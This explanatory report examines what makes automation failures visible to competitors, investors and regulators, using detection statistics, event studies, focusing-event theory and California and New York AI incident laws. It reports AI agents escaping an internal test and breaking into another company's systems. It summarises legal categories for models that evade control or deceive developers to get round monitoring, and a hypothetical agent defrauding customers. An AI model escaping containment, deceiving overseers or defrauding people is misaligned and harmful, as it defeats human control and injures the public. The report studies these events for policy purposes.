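# What makes an automation failure legible to competitors, markets and regulators

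## What a legible failure is and who has to read it

An automation failure happens when an organisation, the operator, gives a machine or program a task that people used to do, and the system causes a loss in carrying it out. The loss may fall on the operator, its customers or people who never dealt with either. Other firms, investors and governments could learn from the failure, but only as far as they can find out what happened. A failure is legible when outsiders can establish that it occurred, what caused it and what loss it caused, well enough to act on the findings.

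Researchers who study how people work with machines disagree about how broadly to define "failure." Skraaning and Jamieson, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), found some definitions too narrow and others too broad, and used three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow ones. Chiou, in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), pointed to the limits of the concept as the boundaries of the system expand. If the system includes the pilots, their training and the airline's schedule, it is hard to say that the automation was what failed. A broad definition works better for examining who learns from a failure. It covers a program that crashes, a program that runs exactly as written on a bad instruction, and a model that predicts worse than its owner believes.

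A failure can be obvious even when its cause or cost is not. When the space shuttle Columbia was lost with its seven crew in 2003, everyone knew at once that something had failed. To find out why, the investigating commission sifted through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor describe a failure that was itself hard to notice. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool drew on a diagnosis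 that a doctor had already made. A nurse looking at one missed case could not have told from it that the tool was unreliable.

### Who holds which data

Whether a failure is legible depends on who is reading it. The operator holds the logs, the settings and the test results, and often the only record of what the system decided. It also has the most to lose from publishing them, so a failure can be plain to the operator and invisible to everyone else. Sometimes customers run into a fault before the operator's monitoring detects it.

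A competitor sees much less: prices, products, press coverage, public filings, and whatever former employees bring with them. It most needs to know the cause, so that it can judge whether the same thing could happen to it. A competitor that learns only that a firm lost money can blame bad management or bad luck and carry on. But if it learns that the firm let a particular kind of system act without a particular kind of check, it can add that check to its own systems without anyone's permission.

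Markets, meaning investors, customers and insurers, can often act on less information. An investor who sees a large loss can sell without understanding it. An insurer has to set a premium, so it needs to know how often such losses occur as well as how large they are. Customers can leave, but they have trouble knowing when they should because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, consumers find it hard to assess the safety of products.

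Regulators can demand documents that competitors and markets lack. But they need firmer proof, because they have to identify a firm, a rule and a harm before they can impose a sanction, and they tend to move slowly. Their decisions can bind a whole industry, as the trading curbs did after the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices fell steeply and largely recovered within the hour.

Research on airlines suggests that regulators also affect how well the other readers learn. In *No Firm Is an Island*, Madsen and Desai (2018) distinguish two processes that follow a serious failure. In one, firms study another firm's failure and try to avoid repeating it. In the other, industry-level bodies such as regulators draw their own lessons and press the whole industry to change. Earlier research had concentrated on the first. Using data on large airlines worldwide from 1981 to 2011, Madsen and Desai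 found that the industry-level bodies were a major driver of improvement, and that airlines learned from failure at different rates depending on how strong and active the monitoring was.

The finding matters for any argument that competition alone will make firms learn from failures. If airlines, which compete hard and whose accidents make headlines, still learned at a pace that depended on outside monitors, then firms whose failures stay out of the news probably depend on such monitors more. The airline evidence can't settle this extrapolation, because air crashes are among the most visible failures and the industry has institutions for studying them that most industries lack. It also has bodies that study events less serious than crashes. Flight Safety Foundation's *Learning From All Operations Concept Note 1* (2022) lists three programmes that pool information from many operators, one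 in the United States, one in Europe and one run by the airlines' international trade association. Pooling may reveal patterns too faint for one airline to notice in its own flights.

People may learn nothing even from a perfectly legible failure. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) names three conditions for learning, and legibility mainly affects opportunity. A rival that fully understands a failure may still decide that the profits are worth the risk.

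### The selection argument

The reason to care about all this is an argument about competition, which runs as follows.

1. Firms that delegate more decisions to automated systems work faster and more cheaply, and gain ground on their rivals.
2. Some of them over-delegate: they hand a system more decisions than its reliability justifies, once one counts all the losses.
3. Those firms suffer failures.
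4. Competitors, markets and regulators see the failures and trace them to the delegation.
5. They hold back, move their money or write rules, and delegation settles closer to what the systems can reliably do.

Step 4 is the one that requires legibility. Competition can penalise over-delegation even if nobody understands the failures. If over-delegation loses money, the firms that practise it will shrink or go under, as the trading firm Knight Capital nearly did in 2012 when its software misfired, and the careful firms will remain. But this mechanism is weaker than it looks. It works only if the losses fall on the operator and exceed what the operator gained. It is also slow when failures are rare, because a reckless firm may prosper for years before one occurs, and its rivals copy it in the meantime.

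A hypothetical example shows how much depends on step 4. Suppose that delegating a certain decision saves a firm $2 million a year but carries a 10% annual chance of a failure costing $50 million. The expected loss is $5 million a year, so the firm is over-delegating. A rival that sees every such failure in its industry can work this out and will hold back from delegating. If only three in ten failures ever become legible, the rival will estimate a 3% chance of failure and an expected loss of $1.5 million a year, which makes delegation seem worthwhile.

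More generally, write *g* for the yearly gain, *p* for the yearly chance of failure, *L* for the loss, *s* for the share of the loss that the operator pays, and *v* for the share of failures that outsiders can read. A rival that takes what it sees at face value, and cares only about its own costs, holds back when

*g* < *v* × *p* × *s* × *L*.

Because *v* and *s* multiply, two moderate shortfalls together can lead a rival to delegate when neither would alone. If 70% of failures are legible and the operator pays in full, the rival expects to lose $3.5 million and doesn't delegate. If every failure is legible and the operator pays half, the rival expects to lose $2.5 million and still doesn't delegate. If 70% are legible and the operator pays half, the expected loss falls to $1.75 million, below the $2 million gain, and the rival delegates. A shrewder rival would correct for the failures it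 cannot see, but it would need some idea of how many there are.

### Two views of where competition leads

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) expects competition to push companies towards delegating to AI, with little to stop it. It argues that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions than people about investment, supply chains and resource allocation. Companies that keep strict human oversight would then fall behind those willing to cede control, and might become uncompetitive. The paper doubts that close oversight could keep up with the speed, scale and complexity of the work. It also expects deployment to outrun regulators, whose task is harder still because the systems are opaque. On this account, step 1 of the selection argument is strong, but step 4 is weaker because regulators, the most powerful readers of failures, could not be relied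 on to read them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to largely restrain itself. Poorly controlled AI, they write, will be "too error prone to make business sense", and the risks of letting systems run tasks from end to end will act as a "natural check" on ceding too much control. They want regulation to reinforce this. Their main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as having a strong safety culture, leads its field. Cruise deployed more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. They think safety helped cause these outcomes. That is a reasonable reading, but it rests on a handful of companies in one industry, and they concede that it is not yet clear how much Tesla's own aggressive approach will hurt it.

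Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if a firm makes a person approve every decision, either the approvals will become a rubber stamp or the firm will lose to a less safe competitor. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues predict. The two groups still disagree about the large middle ground of audits, live monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and whether firms that pay for these do better or worse than firms that don't.

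The two sides also have different systems in mind. Kulveit and colleagues worry most about systems that decide well by commercial standards, in an economy whose growth could mask people's loss of influence over it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe systems that make costly mistakes. The selection argument applies to those mistakes, but selection offers no protection against delegation that is profitable for every firm that tries it, however legible the results.

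Narayanan and Kapoor describe when the check on unreliable systems fails. They note that races to the bottom on safety were common in steamboats, mining, meatpacking, garment factories and early aviation because companies could push the costs of poor safety onto others, and that these races ended when regulation made the companies pay. They also contrast transport, where people can fairly easily trace harm to a vehicle and the company's reputation suffers at once, with social media, where it is extremely hard to establish that a recommendation feed caused a social ill and the research remains contested. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. If they are right, it matters a good deal whether we can tell in advance which uses are which.

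### Six properties, and an older list

Six properties of a failure help to tell them apart:

- Speed: how soon after the failure begins the loss appears.
- Size of loss: how far the loss stands out from ordinary variation.
- Localization in time: whether outsiders can say when the failure began and ended.
- Attribution to one system: whether they can trace the loss to one identified system and its operator.
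- A baseline for comparison: whether they can estimate what would have happened without the system, or with a working one.
- Loss borne by the operator: how much of the damage falls on the organisation that chose to run the system.

Unlike the other items on the list, loss borne by the operator has more to do with who has a reason to respond to the failure than with who can see it. It is included because a rival looks at what a failure did to the firm that had it.

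Political scientists have a similar list for disasters. John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) made the idea precise enough to test on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Under his definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes in full, a "potential focusing event" is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. That harm is or could be "concentrated on a definable geographical area or community of interest", and policymakers and the public learn of the event "virtually simultaneously".

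Suddenness in Birkland's definition largely overlaps with speed and localization in time, and harm corresponds roughly to size. But the definition requires neither attribution nor a baseline. An earthquake has no operator, and nobody asks how many buildings would have collapsed without it. With an automated system, attribution and the baseline are often the hardest things to establish. Birkland also requires harm to be concentrated on some community, whereas the selection argument depends on harm concentrated on the operator. And a competitor, unlike a legislature, can act on a failure that the public never hears about.

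Suddenness can even make a failure harder to attribute. DeLeo and colleagues observe that when an event seems unforeseeable, the people responsible can blame chance instead of human frailty. An operator whose system fails in seconds can make the same excuse.

An event can seize attention without meeting all of Birkland's criteria. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 was rare and harmful, but it was neither sudden nor geographically concentrated, and officials knew about it before the public did. It still took over the agenda of the US Congress, which passed eleven laws on it by the third quarter of 2020. Those laws dealt with the effects of the pandemic and did little to prevent another. Other events have led to greater change. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, for example, broke a long deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

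Birkland put the word "potential" in his definition because nobody can tell how much an event will focus attention until its effects have played out. In a working paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he calls his earlier theory that such events prompt learning about the real problem "at best incomplete". He argues that large events become symbols, and that each side gives them the meaning that suits its policy. The same could happen when an automated system fails. Its operator could blame a careless employee and its critics could blame the whole technology, even when everyone agrees on the date and size of the loss.

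## Speed and size: how soon a loss stands out from ordinary variation

Automated systems lose money even when they work properly. A fraud filter misses some fraud, a pricing program sometimes sells too cheaply, and the total loss varies from week to week. To detect a failure from its losses, an observer has to distinguish the increase it causes from this ordinary variation. This is easy when the increase is large and sudden, but a small or gradual one may take years of figures to identify, and the losses continue in the meantime.

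### How long a reader has to wait

Suppose that when a firm's system is working, its weekly losses vary around a known average with a standard deviation of *s*. (The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average. If losses follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of weeks fall within one standard deviation of the average.) The system then fails, which adds *d* to each week's loss. A reader averages the losses over *n* weeks and raises an alarm if the result is too high. The reader accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when the system is working and wants an 80% chance of catching a real failure. These two percentages, together with *s* and *d*, determine how many weeks the reader needs.

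1. Good and bad weeks partly cancel out, so an average over *n* weeks varies less than a single week does. Its standard deviation is *s*/√*n*.
2. A normally distributed quantity lands more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre 5% of the time. The reader therefore sets the alarm line at 1.645 × *s*/√*n* above the normal level.
3. Once the system has failed, the average centres on a point *d* above the normal level. To clear the line 80% of the time, that centre has to sit 0.842 × *s*/√*n* above the line.
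4. Adding the two distances gives *d* = 2.487 × *s*/√*n*.
5. Rearranging and squaring gives *n* ≈ 6.2 × (*s*/*d*)².

Because of the square, a failure half as large takes four times as long to detect. If *s* is $1 million, three failures of different sizes compare as follows.

| Extra loss per week | Weeks to detect | Total lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million (2*s*) | 1.5 | $3.1 million |
| $500,000 (0.5*s*) | 25 | $12.4 million |
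| $100,000 (0.1*s*) | 618 | $61.8 million |

With weekly figures, the first failure takes two weeks to detect and the last takes almost twelve years. The last failure's weekly loss is a twentieth of the first's, but its total loss before detection is twenty times as large. In general, the total lost before detection is *n* × *d*, or about 6.2 × *s*²/*d*, which grows as *d* shrinks.

Few firms run the same software for twelve years, so the last row is partly hypothetical. More likely, the operator replaces the system for some other reason after three or four years, and the failure ends before anyone learns of it. At the other extreme, Knight Capital's software lost more than $400 million in under an hour, which was obvious without a statistical test. When losses are that far outside the ordinary range, the reader will notice them as soon as they next see any figures.

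### Why the real wait is usually longer

The formula treats each week as independent of the last. Real losses tend to come in runs, because a bad month for the economy or a wave of fraud lasts longer than a week. If the correlation between one week's losses and the next is 0.5, and halves with each further week of separation, the wait roughly triples, so the 25 weeks in the table become about 74. The formula also assumes that the reader knows the normal level of losses and that it doesn't change. A reader who has to estimate it from past data needs still more weeks. If losses include rare, enormous spikes, the standard deviation is a poor guide to what counts as ordinary.

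Speed matters separately from size because the formula measures time only from when losses appear. Suppose a lending program begins approving bad loans in January, and the borrowers start missing payments the following January. A reader who watches missed payments has nothing to test for the first year, and must then wait the additional time given by the formula. The firm may keep making bad loans throughout.

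Some failures also start small and grow. If *s* is $1 million and the extra loss rises by $10,000 each week, a reader who tests from the beginning needs about 63 weeks. By then the firm is losing an extra $630,000 a week and has lost about $20 million in all. A reader who looked only at the latest weekly figure might mistake it for the start of a new, fairly large problem.

The value of *s* also differs between readers, because the operator can look at one system's results by themselves, while a competitor or an investor often sees only the total for the whole firm. If the firm has 16 equal divisions whose losses vary independently, the total has four times the standard deviation of one division, and detection takes 16 times as long. The $2 million failure that the operator could detect in two weeks would take an outsider 25 weeks, and if the firm publishes results quarterly, the outsider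 also has to wait for the next set of accounts. So even if nobody hides anything, the operator can know about a failure for months before an outsider could find it in the results.

### Checking every week

The test described so far suits a reader who checks once, after a number of weeks fixed in advance. Someone who reruns it every week faces a false-alarm risk far above 5%, because each check is another chance to be wrong. A method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", handles repeated checks and doesn't require knowing when the failure began.

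Each week the reader scores the loss by taking the logarithm of how much more likely it would be if the system had failed than if it were working. For normally distributed losses, the score is (*d*/*s*²) × (*x* − *d*/2), where *x* is the week's loss minus the normal level. The reader keeps a running total of the scores, resets it to zero whenever it falls below zero, and raises an alarm when it reaches a chosen threshold, *h*.

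While the system works, the score averages −*d*²/2*s*² a week, so the total keeps falling back to zero. After a failure, the score averages +*d*²/2*s*² a week and the total climbs. Statisticians call the second figure the information in each observation because it measures how strongly the data from a typical week after the failure indicate that it happened.

The height *h* controls false alarms. Starting from zero, the chance that ordinary weeks push the total up to *h* before it falls back is at most *e*^(−*h*), so false alarms come at least *e*^*h* weeks apart on average. A reader who will tolerate one every *T* weeks can therefore set *h* to the natural logarithm of *T*. Since the total climbs by *d*²/2*s*² a week once the system has failed, the delay is roughly

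ln *T* ÷ (*d*²/2*s*²), or 2 × (*s*/*d*)² × ln *T*.

If the reader tolerates one false alarm in 20 years, or 1,040 weeks, ln *T* is about 6.9. The formula then gives a delay of 3.5 weeks when *d* is 2*s*, and 56 weeks when *d* is 0.5*s*. These delays are too high because false alarms are rarer than the simple bound implies. A closer approximation lets the reader set *h* lower for the same rate of false alarms, and gives delays of about 3 and 31 weeks.

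For the smallest failure, with *d* at 0.1*s*, the simple formula breaks down because it gives a delay longer than the average gap between false alarms. The closer approximation gives about 250 weeks. This is shorter than the 618 weeks in the table because the reader is accepting weaker evidence. With a false alarm every 20 years on average, the chance of at least one in any 250-week stretch is about one in five. An operator accused of a failure because of such an alarm could reasonably reply that the alarm may be false.

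Tightening the limit on false alarms from one in 20 years to one in 200 makes the detection delay about a third longer under the simple formula, whereas halving *d* makes it four times as long. A regulator who wants to find failures sooner should therefore ask for cleaner data on individual systems before lowering the standard of proof. CUSUM needs regular figures and an advance estimate of the size of failure to look for, both of which operators usually have. Investors can detect a failure more easily when they know its date, because an event study can then compare the share price around that date with its usual movements.

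### Whether organisations learn more from larger failures

Statistics can show when a careful reader could detect a failure, but not whether anyone will change what they do as a result. Research on accidents suggests that the size of the failure affects this too. In *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, Liu and Triantis report that earlier studies of airlines, mining and orbital launches commonly found a stronger push to learn after more severe failures.

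One of those studies, Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010), compared the effects of failure and success on learning in the global rocket launch industry. According to Liu and Triantis, it found that knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly than knowledge gained from successes. Launches suit this research because each has a date and a fairly clear result. That also makes the study better evidence about how organisations learn from failures they have already noticed than about failures that take years to show. Severe accidents also tend to bring investigations and public pressure, so some of the extra learning may come from those rather than from the size of the loss.

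Organisations can also forget the lessons of a failure. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) describes this cycle in the pharmaceutical industry. After a serious error, organisations pay more attention to safety. As the memory fades, their attention drifts back to other goals, such as innovation, and the risk of another serious error rises. The usual example is the space shuttle programme. NASA lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and official reports described both accidents as preventable and as failures of the whole organisation.

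Liu and Triantis simulated this cycle. In their model, a serious error raises a firm's attention to safety, which then decays. The firm's knowledge of how to prevent errors slowly follows its attention up or down, and another error becomes more likely as that knowledge declines. A firm that has gone a long time without an error therefore becomes more likely to have one. How long a firm took to respond strongly affected how well it learned in later cycles. Firms that put safety first had fewer errors and so learned less from failure.

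The simulation uses no new data, so it can show only what follows from its assumptions. It assumes that a serious error either happens or doesn't in a given month, and that the firm reacts when it does. Many slow failures would never register as errors in such a model. If response delays do as much harm as the simulation suggests, slow failures do even more, because the time taken to detect them adds to any delay in responding.

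Near misses are hard to reconcile with the view that losses drive learning, because they cause little or no loss but may have the same causes as a disaster. A test based on losses will never detect them. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied how near misses affect risky decisions and called them "a missed opportunity for learning" in the study's subtitle. The airlines' pooled safety programmes exist partly so that airlines can learn from near misses.

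Some small failures provoke a large response on their own. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The direct damage was far smaller than that of an air crash or an oil spill, but California's governor ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules within weeks, and its attorney general later sued OpenAI. People were reacting mostly to what the incident suggested about future harm, which Birkland's definition of a focusing event also allows for. They could do so only because the event was strange and easy to describe, whereas a lending program that is slightly too generous is neither.

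### Size as a legal threshold

California and New York both have AI laws that specify a size of loss. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require companies that train "frontier models" to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. New York's act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the state code (New York State Senate, 2026).

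The two laws define a catastrophic risk in the same words, as one can see by comparing the copy of the Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) with the text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It is a risk, both foreseeable and material, that one of these models will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property losses of over $1 billion. All of that harm has to come from "a single incident". The model must also have done one of three things:

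- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A company must report harm that results when such a risk materialises. It must also report any death or bodily injury that results from a loss of control of the model, or from someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Finally, it must report any case in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. This applies even if the deception causes no harm.

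So the threshold is low for physical harm and very high for money. A company has to report if it loses control of a model and one person is hurt. If the only harm is financial and no deception is involved, it has to report only when the loss passes $1 billion. New York's act also excludes any fall in share value from that total, although this is markets' quickest reaction to a failure.

Most over-delegation falls outside these laws, however large the losses. Legislators understandably wrote these laws to deal with catastrophes, such as a model making a weapon, committing theft or escaping control. The laws don't cover a model that prices insurance badly or rejects good job applicants, so the reports are unlikely to show how often delegated decisions go wrong.

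The words "single incident" narrow both laws further. Suppose an AI agent working without supervision cheats a million customers out of $2,000 each, or $2 billion in total. If each sale counts as an incident, none comes near the threshold. A prosecutor could argue that the common fault makes it all one incident, and might succeed, because neither law defines the word. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made that argument easier. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the draft referred to "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and a million similar frauds by one agent would easily count as a course of conduct. The draft also set its casualty figure at more than 100 people. Legislators later halved that figure but removed the wording that would have let small losses be added together.

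Losses from a slow failure take a long time to reach the $1 billion threshold, even if everyone agrees that the failure is one incident. At $1 million a week, they take about 19 years. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the standard is too high and hard to prove, and that companies will interpret such wording narrowly.

The Hugging Face break-in tested California's law, SB 53. At a hearing in August 2026, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators it had let in. At the same hearing, the chair of the State Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. With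 a threshold this high, the state can't tell from a lack of reports whether companies had no serious incidents or kept them to themselves.

California may lower its threshold for reporting incidents. In September 2026 Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations came out in November and include wider incident reporting, independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns (governor's office, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would also cut the deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. New York's deadline is 72 hours. As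 of November 2026 the changes were only proposals, and SB 53's thresholds still applied.

Shorter deadlines help when a company notices a failure at once, but they do little when detection is slow. California's deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident, and New York's from when it has good reason to believe that one has occurred, so if a failure takes 25 weeks to detect, a deadline 13 days shorter hardly matters. Neither law requires a company to detect failures within a set time.

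### Adding small losses together

A regulator can detect some of the failures that thresholds exclude by pooling reports from many operators. Suppose 100 firms use the same faulty system and each loses an extra 0.1*s* a week. A single firm would need 618 weeks to detect the failure. If a regulator adds up the firms' losses, the extra loss is 100 times as large, but the standard deviation of the total is only 10 times as large, because the firms' good and bad weeks partly cancel out. The wait falls by a factor of 100, to about six weeks.

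This assumes that the firms' ordinary losses vary independently, which is optimistic. A recession or a new kind of fraud hits all of them together, and adding more firms doesn't average out the effect. If such shared causes account for a tenth of the variance in each firm's weekly losses, 100 firms need about 67 weeks to detect the failure, which is still far less than the 618 weeks a single firm needs. Adding more firms can't reduce the wait below about 62 weeks.

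California and New York both require an annual report that combines incidents, but the reports will cover only critical safety incidents, so small losses will never enter the total. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce these reports from January 2027, and New York's will begin a year later. Both states will publish the information in anonymised form and exempt the original incident reports from public-records laws, so competitors may never find out which system failed, although regulators will be able to study each incident.

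SB 53 also provides no regular way to revisit its thresholds. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review each year which models and developers the law should cover, but the review does not cover the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. New York's annual report, by contrast, must include any changes to the act that the responsible office recommends.

A scheme to catch small failures would collect less detail about many more events. Operators could submit the date, the system and version, the type of decision and an estimate of the loss, and the regulator could combine the reports by system. It would need to know which system each firm was using, which is sometimes hard to establish, and it would need staff to sort the reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, lists how to triage incident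 information among the design choices that will shape California's approach for years.

Voluntary reports can increase even when failures don't. After a summer of headlines about rogue AI agents, operators may report events they would have ignored in the spring. To tell whether failures have increased, a regulator needs to know how many decisions the systems made and how many went wrong, and needs some assurance that operators apply the same reporting standard from month to month.

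## Localization in time: whether the failure can be dated

A slow failure can still have an exact starting date. If a lending program approves bad loans because of a new version the bank installed on January 3, the failure began that day, however long the borrowers take to default. A fault that causes brief, obvious mistakes can be harder to date. An online shop's pricing program might occasionally offer a $500 camera for $5 for a few seconds. Any customer can see the mistake, but nobody may be able to tell when the program became prone to such mistakes or whether the fault is gone.

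To date a failure, outsiders have to narrow its event window, the interval within which they know it began and ended. The failure may become public much later. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, covers about a hundred entries added between August and October 2025 to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and notes that some of the events "surfaced belatedly". *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and corporate disclosures, merges the records of three such databases and treats an "ongoing episode", along with any later lawsuits and investigations, as one incident. This sensibly avoids counting the same scandal several times, but an incident can then last for years, and anyone studying how investors reacted to it has to choose a day.

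### How an event study works

Researchers measure investors' response to news with an event study, which compares a share's return around the day of the news with the return it would probably have had without the news. The method is widely used in financial economics. In *Econometrics of Event Studies*, Kothari and Warner (2006) counted 565 papers that used it, published in five journals between 1974 and 2000.

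1. Choose the day on which investors learned of the event, and a window of one or more days around it.
2. Estimate the expected return for each day in the window. The simplest estimate is the share's own average over earlier months. A common alternative, the market model, works out how the share usually moves with the whole market and applies that to the market's actual return on the day.
3. Subtract the expected return from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return. If a share that usually moves one for one with the market falls 12% on a day when the market falls 2%, its abnormal return is −10%.
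4. Add up the abnormal returns over the window.
5. Divide the total by its standard deviation to get the test statistic. If abnormal returns are independent from day to day, the standard deviation of the total over *L* days is √*L* times that of a single day.

Suppose a share's abnormal returns have a daily standard deviation of 2%, and a failure cuts the share's value by 10%. If a reader knows the day the news came out, the test statistic (the size of the loss divided by the standard deviation) is 10 ÷ 2, or 5. If returns follow a normal distribution, chance alone would produce a fall that large less than once in a million days. If the reader knows only that the news came out at some point in 250 trading days, about a year, the standard deviation of the total abnormal return is 2% × √250, or 31.6%, and the statistic is about 0.3. The statistic falls below 1.645, the one-sided 5% significance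 threshold, once the window is longer than nine days. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss, the window can be no longer than four days.

A reader without a date could look for the single worst day of the year instead of adding up the whole year. That works better, but each of the 250 days could produce a false alarm. To keep the overall risk of one at 5%, the reader has to ignore any fall smaller than about 7%. The chances of detecting the loss are then as follows.

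| Loss due to the failure | Reader knows the day | Reader looks for the worst day of the year | Reader adds up the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99% | 93% | 9% |
| 6% | 91% | 30% | 7% |
| 3% | 44% | 2% | 6% |

A reader can therefore spot a huge one-day loss without knowing when the failure happened, but needs the date to detect a moderate one. Even the middle column is optimistic, because real shares have more extreme days than a normal distribution allows. Brown and Warner (1985), in *Using Daily Stock Returns*, found that over roughly a year a typical share's best and worst days lay about 7.6 standard deviations apart. In normally distributed data, fewer than one sample in a hundred would show a gap above 6.9. A reader who finds a terrible day must still show that the automated system contributed to it, since the cause may have been a poor earnings report.

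Because the method depends on the day of the news, it can give a clear result for a failure that nobody can date, as long as the news comes out all at once. If the bank reveals its bad loans in one announcement and its shares drop 10%, rivals can tell that the loans were costly, but not which change to the lending program was to blame. If the same news leaks out evenly over 20 trading days, the statistic is only 1.1. If investors suspected trouble beforehand, they will already have marked the shares down, and the abnormal return will understate the loss.

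### What a longer window costs

Brown and Warner used real share prices to measure how a longer window affects detection. They drew 250 samples of 50 shares, gave each share a random "event" day between 1962 and 1979, and added an artificial return of 1% on that day. Using the market model, they detected the added return in 80% of the samples when they tested only the right day, but in 13% when they tested an 11-day window and placed the return on a random day within it. With an added return of 2%, the figures were almost 100% and 37%. Their earlier simulations with monthly returns had detected a 1% effect about a third as often as the one-day test.

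Kothari and Warner worked out the same trade-off for an effect of 10%, using the volatility of US shares between 1990 and 2002. Six shares are enough to detect the effect practically every time if all of it falls on one known day, but if it is spread over six months, even 200 shares are enough only 65% of the time. Kothari and Warner acknowledge that these figures are rough, because they assume that returns are independent and that every share in a sample is equally volatile.

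Share price volatility varies widely between firms. Kothari and Warner put the average standard deviation of daily returns at 5.3%, with 1.4% for the least volatile tenth of shares and 11.8% for the most volatile tenth. A 10% loss on a known day is therefore about 7 standard deviations for a share in the least volatile tenth, but less than 1 for a share in the most volatile. The most volatile tenth consists largely of very small firms and firms with low share prices, so an investor could know exactly which day a small company's AI system failed and still learn little from its share price.

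Long windows also produce more false alarms. The expected return on a typical share is about 0.05% a day, so an estimate that is wrong by half is off by only 0.025% in one day. Over 250 days the error grows to more than 6%, which a reader could mistake for the cost of a failure. Kothari and Warner (1997), in *Measuring long-horizon security price performance*, found that multi-year tests designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate sometimes had a rate above 30%. A critic who blames a firm's two-year decline on its use of AI therefore has weak evidence, as does a firm that cites its rising share price as proof that its AI works.

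### Event studies of AI failures

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. As with pooled loss reports, averaging over many failures can reveal a loss too small to detect in one. With a three-day window and a daily standard deviation of 2%, a reader has an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of 0.8% across 120 independent failures, but a single firm's shares would have to fall by 8.6% for the same chance of detection. The average helps a board decide whether AI failures matter in general, but it doesn't help a rival judge a particular failure.

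*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024), a much smaller study, found a much larger loss, with an average short-term abnormal return of −21.04% across five US firms. With so few firms, one can dominate the average. A single fall of 80% would account for about three quarters of the total loss. The study also found that the wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. If that figure is right, investors treated the incidents almost entirely as the problem of the firms that had them. They may have been correct, but their reaction put little pressure on other banks to check their systems.

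Both results come from failures that could be dated, because an event study needs a date. The 120 failures are therefore a poor guide to what AI failures cost in general. Failures that emerged slowly, or that nobody outside the firm noticed, may have cost more or less, and we can't tell which from share prices.

A date also does not isolate an event if other news arrives on the same day. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) studied how 31 companies' shares responded to news about AI agents' capabilities, rather than to failures. Around February 24, 2026, trading volume rose sharply among vendors that service old software, but almost as much among comparison firms (0.73 against 0.70 on a logarithmic scale). Either the news affected both groups or something else was moving the market. The paper describes its results as exploratory.

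Researchers can largely avoid this problem if they have an exact enough timestamp. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* uses OpenAI's incident reports to date 21 complete ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US trading hours. It compares trading in each five-minute interval of an outage with trading in the same share at the same time of day over the previous five trading days. Unrelated news is unlikely to start and stop with 21 separate outages. The study examines how small investors trade when they lose access to ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure what the outages cost OpenAI. Bad delegated decisions rarely leave such a record because the service keeps running, which makes the failure less obvious than an outage.

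### Finding the change that caused it

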